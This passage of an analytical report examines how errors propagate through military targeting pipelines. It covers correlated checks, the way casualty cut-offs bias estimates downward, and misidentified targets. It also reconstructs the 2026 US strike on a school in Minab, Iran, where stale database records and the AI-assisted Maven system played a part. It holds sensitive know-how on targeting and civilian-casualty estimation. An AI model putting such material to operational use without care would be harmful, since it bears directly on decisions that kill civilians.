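Engineers have a simple way to calculate how much protection a second check adds when both checks can fail for the same reason. It is called the beta-factor model, and Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe it as the de facto standard because IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, considers it. Let Q be the chance that either check misses an error, and let β (beta) be the share of those misses that have a common cause. Then:

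chance that both checks miss = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers errors that both checks miss because of the common cause, and the second covers errors that both miss for unrelated reasons.

Suppose a database contains 10,000 wrong records and each of two checks misses 10 percent of them. If the checks are independent, both miss the same 1 percent, or 100 records. But if half of each check's misses have a common cause, both miss the same 500 records for that reason. Each check also misses another 500 for unrelated reasons, and about 25 of these overlap by chance. In total, about 525 wrong records, or 5.25 percent, get past both checks. The table applies the same model to other arrangements, also with invented numbers.

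| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One check | 10% |
| Two checks, no common cause | 1% |
| Two checks, half of misses share a cause | 5.25% |
| Three checks, half of misses share a cause | 5.01% |
| Two checks, a tenth of misses share a cause | 1.81% |

A third check of the same kind achieves almost nothing here. Reducing the common cause's share from a half to a tenth cuts the errors by about two thirds without adding a check. A military could do this by making the second check independent, with different data or methods from the first. For example, someone could look at a recent photograph of the school and ignore the database entry.

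The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause defeats every check completely, whereas a tired analyst with the wrong database entry might still notice a playground. A larger problem is that nobody outside the militaries knows β for targeting. To measure it, a military would have to record which steps failed in each bad strike, and Khan found that the Pentagon's assessment forms had no boxes for the specific factors behind a fatal error.

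There is better data on whether AI systems make the same mistakes as one another, which matters if a military wants to use one program to check another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the quality of other models' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. That sounds low, but it meant that the ten judges supplied about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard statistical formula shows why:

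effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With ten judges, this gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

Buying the second program from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, which supports mixing suppliers, but also between models that were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence among the best judges even when they came from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different type of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. All three studies concern models that answer questions or grade text, and the errors of military targeting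 programs may overlap more or less than these do. But if two programs read the same wrong database entry, they can fail together even if they work differently.

### The cut-off lets the low estimates through

A casualty cut-off can make the estimates for approved strikes too low even if every target is genuine, the database is correct, and the casualty estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average.

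In this invented example, equal numbers of buildings hold 10, 20 and 30 people, and a strike would kill everyone inside. The estimate for each building is equally likely to be half the true number, correct, or one and a half times the true number. That gives nine equally likely cases.

| People in the building | Estimate if too low | Estimate if right | Estimate if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
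| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Across all nine cases, the mean estimate and the mean true number are both 20. If a strike can go ahead only when its estimate is 20 or less, six cases pass. Their mean estimate is 12.5, but the buildings hold 16.7 people on average, a third more. One of the six holds 30 people, 10 over the limit. In the three blocked cases, the estimates are too high on average, with a mean of 35 for buildings that hold a mean of 26.7 people.

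The estimator has no bias, so the gap comes entirely from the selection. A strike on a building with 30 people is approved only if the estimate is too low, and a strike on a building with 20 people is rejected only if the estimate is too high. Underestimates are therefore more common among the approved strikes, and overestimates among the rejected ones.

Decision analysts call a closely related problem the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to be worth less than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first when its estimate is too high. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one.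 The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high, and with ten options it is 1.54 too high.

A commander who wants few civilian deaths is looking for low numbers, so the disappointment takes the form of more deaths than expected.

Smith and Winkler's proof covers picking the best option, but a short argument extends the result to applying a cut-off. If an unbiased method estimated one building's occupants many times, its errors would average out to zero. If the building holds more people than the cut-off allows, every estimate that passes is too low. Otherwise, every estimate that fails is too high, so the estimates that pass must be too low on average, unless none fail. Selection by a cut-off therefore never makes unbiased estimates too high on average, and it makes them too low whenever errors are large enough to change some decisions.

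An error shared by many estimates affects the two problems differently. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors reduce the optimizer's curse, since an error that raises every option's estimate equally does not change which one looks best. Correlation does not reduce the problem with a cut-off, because staff compare each building with a fixed number rather than with other buildings. If the Gaza phone model understated how many people remained in a sector, every building there would get a low figure and many could pass together. Over a long campaign, the average gap would be about the same as with separate errors, but the worst mistakes would come in clusters.

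The same pressure applies to a single target when planners keep revising it until the estimate is low enough. In 2015, US specialists prepared a strike on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, for the Dutch air force, which would fly only missions expected to kill no civilians. They "worked and reworked the target," Khan writes, until their model showed no civilian deaths. A huge secondary explosion followed the strike, and as many as 70 civilians died, many from displaced families living in abandoned houses nearby. The estimate was wrong mainly because the planners did not know about the families and the US method leaves out secondary explosions. These were omissions rather than random errors, so Hawija isn't a pure case of the optimizer's curse. But revising the plan could not correct either omission, and it may have made the estimate of zero seem unusually careful.

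Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with what is already known about typical values. In the nine-case example, an estimate of 15 means the building holds either 10 people or 30, with equal probability, so the better figure is 20. If an analyst adjusts every estimate in this way, the same six strikes pass, but the mean estimate the commander sees for them rises from 12.5 to the correct 16.7.

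To do this, an analyst has to know how many people such buildings usually hold and how far off the estimates usually are. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, objects that decision-makers often have no good source for those probabilities. For air strikes, they would have to come from careful counts of the dead, which militaries seldom make. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments that Khan obtained.

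A cruder fix is to make every estimate deliberately high, as the US occupancy tables do by assuming maximum densities. Raising all nine estimates by a third would leave five cases under the cut-off and shrink the gap between estimate and truth from 33 percent to 9 percent. The US method may therefore already offset the selection effect, at least where its tables apply.

The cut-off still saves lives in this example, since striking all nine buildings would kill an average of 20 people per building. A stricter limit would save more, but it would also make the approved estimates less reliable. With a cut-off of 10, three buildings pass with a mean estimate of 8.3 people, but they actually hold 13.3 on average.

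Selecting strikes by their casualty estimates also makes wrong database entries more common among approved strikes than on the original list. Suppose a list has 1,000 buildings, and 10 of them are schools recorded as barracks, each with a casualty estimate of zero. If the cut-off blocks 40 percent of the other 990, it leaves 594 of them and all 10 schools. The misrecorded schools' share rises from 1 percent to almost 1.7 percent. The reverse mistake, a barracks recorded as a school, would usually keep the building from becoming a target.

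### The wrong man

When the target is a person, a mistake about who he is affects both the civilian casualty estimate and the expected military benefit. For example, an army's file might name a man as a militant and list four relatives in his house, giving a casualty estimate of four. But the man is a civilian who has a militant's old phone. The strike kills all five people, so the estimate was one too low. The more serious error is that the commander weighed the four expected deaths against the benefit of killing a militant, which the strike could not provide.

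A more accurate count of the relatives would not have helped, because the casualty estimate takes the target's identity as given.

The next table extends the example to 100 such strikes. In every row, the forecasts in the files total 400 civilian deaths. One row uses the 10 percent error rate implied by the army's reported check of Lavender, and the other rows use invented rates.

| Wrongly named men | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Civilians killed in strikes with no militant |
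|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 410 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 430 | 150 |

In the last row, the forecast is off by only 7 percent, but more than a third of the civilian deaths came from strikes that had no military purpose. A military that audited its casualty estimates without rechecking the targets would conclude that its process was working well.

A military may never discover the mistake, because its records will list the person it killed as an enemy. On 6 January 2017, a US strike planned in advance hit what planners believed was a headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul. They expected no civilian casualties, but the bombs killed 16 civilians in three family homes. A nearby house that fighters did use was untouched. Afterward, the drone crew saw a wounded man being helped from the ruins and took him for a fighter. The military reviewed 82 seconds of video, saw no dead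 civilians and rejected the report of civilian deaths. It accepted the report in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the Times. The mistake about the building affected the target file, the casualty estimate and the military's reading of the evidence that could have exposed both errors.

Cases like this make official statistics on misidentification hard to trust. The Pentagon's records attributed only 4 percent of cases to it, but at the strike sites that the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured. Lewis and a colleague had warned in a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs that US reports probably undercounted misidentification, since few troops were on the ground to discover it. The 4 percent figure also seems inconsistent with a footnote in the US instruction, which attributes most collateral damage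 incidents to misidentified targets.

*Response to the New York Times Civilian Casualty Files*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, replies that the reporters visited 103 strike sites in a campaign that dropped more than 118,000 munitions. This is a fair objection to any claim about how often strikes killed civilians, but it has less force against the finding on causes, which compares one group of harmful strikes with another. Still, the reporters did not visit a random sample, so the true share could be well above or below 17 percent.

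### Can more safeguards make things worse?

After a bad strike, the natural response is to add another check. Two social scientists have given reasons to be careful about that.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows quickly and automatically from the one before, leaving little slack to stop and isolate a fault. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

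A linked pipeline fits the second description better than the first. If a casualty estimate appears as soon as software proposes a target, and a commander approves dozens of strikes a day, there is little time to find a wrong record. But planners can foresee how a wrong building code would spread from one part of a file to another. The coupling is also partly a choice, whereas in a reactor it is physical processes that determine how quickly operators must act. A barracks will usually still be there tomorrow, so a commander loses little by holding the file for another check. Waiting is harder when the target is a man who has just come home, because he may leave again.

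Perrow's critics included researchers who studied "high reliability" organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run fast, dangerous operations with few accidents. The researchers credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff can halt the work. Air campaigns could copy much of this, but they lack the immediate feedback that a carrier gets. Everyone on a carrier knows at once when a plane misses the deck, whereas the strike on the Mosul homes counted as a success for more than three years.

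Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, extended Perrow's theory to the safeguards themselves. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) gives three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites might make the sites less secure. An added safeguard can introduce a fault that defeats the others, as when a new guard is working for the thieves. People can relax because they assume someone else is watching, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

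Each of these has a plausible counterpart in targeting. A new program that updates the shared database could introduce many errors. A lawyer may assume that the intelligence staff have confirmed what a building is, while the intelligence staff assume that the lawyer will reject doubtful cases. As for bigger risks, Lewis told Khan that US forces had used precision weapons to attack in places where they previously could not have, and said, "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians."

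Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, replied to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He described more ways extra guards could do harm and cited some evidence of such effects at US plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But he noted that the arguments, as Sagan acknowledged, show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. Adding guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

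Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation of a generic security system. Common faults made the system less secure as guards were added, while shirking wasted effort and worsened the effect of common faults. Overconfidence did not make the system backfire, but this result may not carry over to air campaigns, because a commander who trusts the safeguards can approve more strikes, each exposing more people to any remaining errors.

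The beta-factor table partly supports Bunn. Even when half of the misses share a cause, two checks let through 5.25 percent of errors, compared with 10 percent for one check. A second check is usually worth having. A third or fourth check of the same type adds little, and the drawbacks Sagan describes could easily outweigh that gain.

### When linking the two steps helps

Keeping the target list and the casualty estimate entirely separate can also cause errors. Staff make mistakes when they copy data by hand, and if someone corrects a record in one system, the other may keep the old version. In a linked pipeline, an analyst who changes the school's code from "barracks" to "school" can withdraw the target and correct the estimate at the same time.

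Linking can also help find errors if information travels in both directions. Suppose phone signals or drone video show about 200 people arriving at the "barracks" each morning and leaving in the early afternoon, with nobody there at night or on the weekly day of rest. Soldiers sleep in a barracks, so this pattern is strange. If the software only passes information forward, it will put 200 people in the file or recommend a night strike. If it also passes information back, it can return the file to the staff who vet targets so they can check whether the building is a barracks.

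Some invented numbers show how much this might achieve. Of 1,000 buildings listed as barracks, 20 are really something else. An odd pattern of occupancy shows up at 80 percent of the wrongly listed buildings and 5 percent of the real barracks. The software would then flag 16 wrong records and 49 correct ones. Staff would reexamine 65 files instead of 1,000, and about one in four would be a mistake. The other 935 would include only four wrong records.

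Occupancy data can reveal a mislabeled building only if it comes from somewhere other than the building's recorded function. If the software looks up "barracks" in a table and fills in a typical number of soldiers, the number will always match the label, even if the label is wrong.

People who notice an anomaly also have to ask whether the target is wrong. In February 2017, the US military planned a strike on a hospital in Mosul. It had taken the hospital off the no-strike list after concluding that civilians had left the area and that only the Islamic State was using the building. In the week before the strike, analysts looked at images of children "interacting" with the hospital, as the report put it, and decided that bombing at night would deal with the problem. The strike killed four civilians and injured six. The images were independent evidence that gave the analysts reason to doubt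 the military's conclusion, but they used them to adjust the casualty estimate when they should have reassessed the target.

Published models do not yet cover this problem. The nearest is probably *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), which simulates a person and an AI system spending an hour planning an attack, without bombs or missiles, on an air-defense network. They weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians who would lose their fiber-optic connections. The simulated team first reaches a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the advantage falls below zero while the expected harm stays high. This resembles the case of the wrongly named man, where the military gain disappears and the civilian deaths remain. But the cause in the simulation is general uncertainty, not a false record that affects both sides of the balance.

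Research on self-driving cars has come closer to tracing how errors spread. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes how researchers put errors into a simulated vehicle and separated the original faults from those they caused further along. Their model predicted failures better than benchmark reliability models. A military could run a similar experiment on a copy of its own pipeline by relabeling some schools as barracks and counting how many reached a commander with an estimate of zero civilian casualties.

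## How did outdated data lead to the strike on a school in Minab?

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, used a building that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. US records still listed the site as military on 28 February 2026, when at least two missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had been visible on satellite images for years, and at least one American analyst had noticed it.

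The Pentagon has not published its findings. Satellite images, videos and the names of the dead show what happened on the ground. Almost everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from current and former officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and several press accounts rely on the same few people.

### From naval base to school

In 2013 the building stood in the same compound as the base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes a July investigation by CNN. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a September Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image that showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch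 and playground markings. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), which also draws on the CNN investigation, reports that an image from December 2025 showed what looked like a crowd playing in the schoolyard.

In 2019, an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran saw that the site had changed and now included a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the note never reached commanders. *Обо всем знали* (Manson, 2026), the Russian version of a Bloomberg report from June, attributes this account to unnamed sources, one of whom gave the year. At least two of the databases that analysts use for notes on images have never been linked to the official one.

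Other outlets describe the discovery differently. The New York Times had reported that an analyst noticed years earlier that the building looked like a school and told one person. One of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had detected the change. These accounts may all describe the same event. If any of them is right, some part of US intelligence had the information long before the war.

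Manson's sources said staff reviewed the site several times after 2019 without changing the database. These reviews may matter more than the lost note, because each one was a new chance to notice the school. The Times reported that targeting staff were using images that nobody had updated for seven years. If the seven years are counted back from the strike, the images dated from about 2019, when the soccer pitch and painted walls were already there, so their age does not fully explain the mistake. The images may have been too coarse to show a playground, or the reviewers may have checked the location and relied on the existing label for the building's function.

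### The last days before the war

As the war approached, and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders pressed lower-ranking officers to supply targets quickly, three sources told CNN. The pressure fell on intelligence analysts and on US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to Xinhua, they first updated information on "high-level" targets, meaning missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile equipment that posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, the information on many "low-level" targets, including the site in Minab, was out of date, some of it by a decade.

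The work was done in that order because a launcher can move overnight and kill American troops the next day, whereas a building stays put. But a building's use can change while its coordinates remain correct.

The military's databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, according to CNN. They did so for "expediency," according to two of the sources in a later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The New Arab attributes that explanation to three. None of the commanders has publicly explained the decision.

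It is also unclear how specific the warnings were. The New Arab describes them as alerts built into the platform on which staff develop targets. If most Iranian records carried the same alert, it could not have told a commander which building was a school. It would still have shown that the list as a whole was not ready, so commanders could have waited, struck only the updated targets or accepted the risk. (A later section covers what the law required of them.)

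Target vetting should have caught the outdated data, but current US doctrine makes vetting optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Manson's report as carried by the Los Angeles Times. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but nobody has said publicly whether that review included formal vetting.

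The military's inquiry reached the preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to a New York Times report that ran in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Another printing of the report, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, adds that investigators did not yet fully understand how the old data had reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had anything newer.

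### The strike and its death toll

The war began on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. The authorities then announced that the school was closing, and staff started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Many parents later said the strike came half an hour or less after that first notice. Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian harm, has collected dozens of accounts of what followed.

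Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher, was in the schoolyard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 a.m. She recalled a second hitting the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room and the principal began calling parents before the second missile hit that part of the school. This suggests a longer gap than Zakeri remembered. Iran's education ministry reported three strikes.

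The missiles seem to have hit where planners aimed them. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a precision strike severely damaged the school at around the time of the attacks on the naval base. If the missiles did hit their intended target, Minab was a case of misidentification, and neither a more accurate missile nor a smaller blast radius would have made a difference.

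Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. Airwars' count of at least 157 is the best supported because the group has a name for every person in it. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* lists 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a total of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars had matched 152 of those names to independent sources by the time it compared the lists.

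The higher figures are mostly older or secondhand. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and Manson's June report put the total at nearly 200. Cohen cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. But the Guardian quoted state media as saying that 168 people were killed in all, and the prosecutor also treated 168 as the earlier total. The 182 figure may therefore count some of the adults twice.

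Boys studied on the ground floor of Shajareh Tayyebeh and girls on the floor above, though many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

### From MIDB to Maven

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which also supplies the codes for no-strike lists. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. If an analyst sees a new wall on a satellite image, the target record stays the same until somebody updates it.

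The DIA, which oversees MIDB, has been building a replacement called the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which is supposed to automate more of the work with machine learning but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder. Xinhua names both MARS and MIDB as carrying the warnings, so MARS held at least some Iranian target data by 2026. Any errors in entries moved from MIDB to MARS will remain unless someone checks the entries during the move.

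CENTCOM planners mainly use another layer, the Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as a program to analyze drone and reconnaissance images automatically, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson said an officer on the project wanted a broader tool, a single digital map with built-in AI on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Palantir's current version combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, and uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to search and summarize documents.

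A former senior defense official gave a similar account in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialists designate a building years in advance, with layers of oversight, and the target databases then appear in Maven. Once a building is in the database, it may go unreviewed until someone considers striking it.

For a fixed building, Maven makes it much quicker to find an existing record, rank it, match it with a weapon and pass it on for approval. Someone can also use Maven to help check the record by comparing images or searching other sources. If no one does, a dot on the map looks much the same whether the information behind it is a week or ten years old.

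*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. US forces used it at a very high tempo. Erfan reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, after an order in late February for an extensive assault. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 in the first days. Israel struck an average of about 430 targets a day in its first 35 days in Gaza, but comparing that average with an opening day is imperfect because a military can prepare many opening-day targets in advance.

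### Why old records pile up

Suppose 2 percent of the sites in a target database change their use each year. The rate is invented, since no military has published a real one. If nobody checks the entries, the share that no longer match the site after n years is:

share wrong = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

| Years since the last real check | Entries now wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |

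An entry for a barracks that has become a supply depot counts as wrong here, but the depot may still be a lawful target. If one change in ten turns a military site into a civilian one, about 18 of 1,000 ten-year-old entries would now be civilian sites. A force that struck all 1,000 would hit all of them, though an analyst who checked only a handful of entries could easily find none.

Routine maintenance can still leave many database entries wrong. Suppose a database lists 10,000 sites, and about 2% of the correct entries go out of date each year. If staff recheck a random tenth of the entries each year and fix every error they find, the number of wrong entries will keep rising until it reaches about 1,670, or one in six. At that point, staff correct about 167 entries a year and about 167 others go out of date.

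Militaries concentrate on rechecking targets in countries where they are fighting or expect to fight. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that in the mid-2010s, some of the target data on places like Syria, where the US had little combat experience, was 10 to 20 years out of date. Intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. From 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, the intelligence agencies set out to refresh several thousand old targets there. Updating the critical information took more than a year.

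That last figure shows why it is risky to leave the review until a strike is likely. Thousands of checks must then be done at once, in the weeks when commanders most want the targets, and there may be too few people to do them. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the former Project Maven director, described targeting as a moribund career field after two decades of counterterrorism and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

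### How an old record comes to look new

A target record can have separate dates for when a satellite took the image, when an analyst decided what the building was, when somebody last edited the entry and when somebody last approved the target. Only the first two are much help in judging whether the building's label is still right.

In an invented example, an analyst uses a 2013 image to label a building as part of a naval base. In 2022 a reviewer confirms the coordinates and renews the approval. In 2025 a technician transfers the entry to a new database, and in February 2026 a planner copies it to the target list for a coming campaign. The record now has a February 2026 date, but none of the three people who handled it after 2013 has looked at a newer image of the building. The planner may even feel reassured to find the same label in both databases and on the target list, although every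 copy comes from the analyst's judgment about the 2013 image.

Copying also makes errors harder to correct, because a change to the original entry may not reach the target list. Manson reports that an unpublished US targeting document, revised in April 2026, directs the whole targeting system to exchange standardized intelligence and not to rely on local databases.

There is no public evidence that a misleading date contributed to the Minab strike. But staff reportedly went over the site repeatedly and left the old label unchanged each time, which is what one would expect if a review could renew an entry without new evidence about the building. The US 90-day rule for images does not cover database entries, so it would not have prevented such a renewal.

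### Labels last for years, head counts for hours

The school in Minab had been mislabeled for roughly ten years, and the number of people inside was changing by the minute. A building's function may stay the same for decades, but its occupancy can change completely within a few hours.

Iran's education ministry said the school had 264 pupils. On an ordinary Saturday, the building would have been almost empty at night but could have held nearly 300 people, including staff, by late morning. On 28 February, teachers were already sending children home when the first missile hit. Many more might have left if it had hit an hour later. An occupancy estimate from the previous evening would have been useless by 11:16, and even one from 11:00 would have needed updating.

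The two kinds of information therefore need to be updated differently. Checking a building once a year would usually be enough to identify a new school. To estimate who is inside, planners have to rely on a known routine, such as school hours, or on observation shortly before the strike. Planners who don't know that the building is a school have no reason to look up school hours.

The public accounts of the investigation do not mention a casualty estimate for the site, so it is unknown whether anyone made one or what the figure was. Under the US method, coding the building as purely military would have left its occupants out of the estimate. If planners had coded it as a school and assumed a direct hit during school hours with every pupil present, the estimate would have been at least 264. Former military leaders told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed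 from the list, so planners might never have calculated that number.

Planners could have discovered the mistake by watching the building for a few mornings and seeing children arrive, but nobody has reported that they did.

### What part did AI play?

Officials first explained the error in March, when they told The New York Times that it probably reflected a human mistake common in wartime and was unlikely to have been caused by new technology. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel, was also told that the likely cause was an intelligence error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, whom US forces had misidentified.

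The reported history supports this view. If someone had entered the 2019 note in MIDB and changed the building's code, a search for military sites would not have returned it, with or without Maven. The label also predates the software, and Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets.

It is less clear what the software did with that list. The Decoder says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Both could be true if the software mainly selected and ranked sites that people had already put in the database. No account shows that a program classified the school as military on its own.

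Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and a simple internet search could have found the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. Military experts told Albergotti they did not know whether anyone had requested an image comparison for Minab.

Albergotti's argument is plausible, and the signs were not subtle by 2018. The main published evidence against it is a set of Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. Image software has improved since then, and recognizing a vehicle is a different task from noticing a new wall. The more serious problem with the argument is that an analyst had reportedly found the school in 2019, but the military failed to get that finding into the target record.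 Software that found the school would not have helped either if it had saved the result in the same unconnected tool.

An account less favorable to AI emerged in September. According to Erfan, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts, including in the offices that protect civilians. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, also lists excessive use of Maven among the causes. Both headlines present AI as the main cause, which goes further than the findings the pieces describe.

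Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The addition suggests that Maven did not make this check before the strike and that staff who had counted on one were mistaken, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

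This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases warned that the Iranian data was out of date, people should not have needed Maven to point it out. Perhaps different people were involved, with commanders overriding a general warning while more junior staff assumed that the software would catch individual bad records. Each group could then have thought that the other safeguard was enough. This is a guess, and the published reporting does not say who saw which warning.

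Speed probably mattered, although it is difficult to separate the software's effect from that of the orders. Commanders wanted a large opening attack, and Maven helped them prepare one in the time they had. With a smaller target list or another few weeks, staff might have reviewed the "low-level" sites. But they might also have renewed the old label, as earlier reviewers had done when there was no war. The evidence is strongest that people failed to update the record. There is also good evidence that haste removed a late chance to correct it, and little evidence that an AI model misread the building.

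### The unpublished investigation

Militaries normally examine their strikes in a three-stage process called battle damage assessment. Cohen's sources said that analysts finished the first two stages within a week, which was enough to indicate that the US had hit a school. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. President Donald Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran was to blame.

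In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant images and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered this stage, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. One thought leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. A US official said instead that the case needed an independent inquiry, which was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. The source replied that they could have.

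Manson reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, ordered that inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM then held on to them. The US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources said the command had limited access to the interviews with service members to a handful of officers. That could keep useful lessons from people still choosing targets in Iran.

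On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

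According to Erfan, officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the strike was still under investigation.

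## Can people catch errors in the time they are given?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer approving every strike would have had about that long for each. In practice many people share the work, so a better measure is how many hours of work a careful review of the whole list would take.

Real times vary a great deal, but suppose an analyst needs four hours to re-vet one target by finding a recent image, comparing it with the old one and looking for other evidence of what the building is now. A thousand targets would then take 4,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 500 analysts. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on a name in Gaza. At that rate, one person could finish the thousand targets in under six hours.

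Time pressure is less of a problem for buildings, because staff can vet planned targets months ahead. At four hours per target, 50 analysts could re-vet 1,000 targets in ten working days. The site in Minab had been a school for roughly a decade, so a shortage of time on 28 February can't explain why its record was still wrong. Time runs short when staff add targets at the last minute, or when they discover just before a war that much of an old list needs checking again. If a commander asks for 200 more targets the day before an attack, reviewing them at the same rate would take 100 analysts a full shift.

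### Twenty people instead of two thousand

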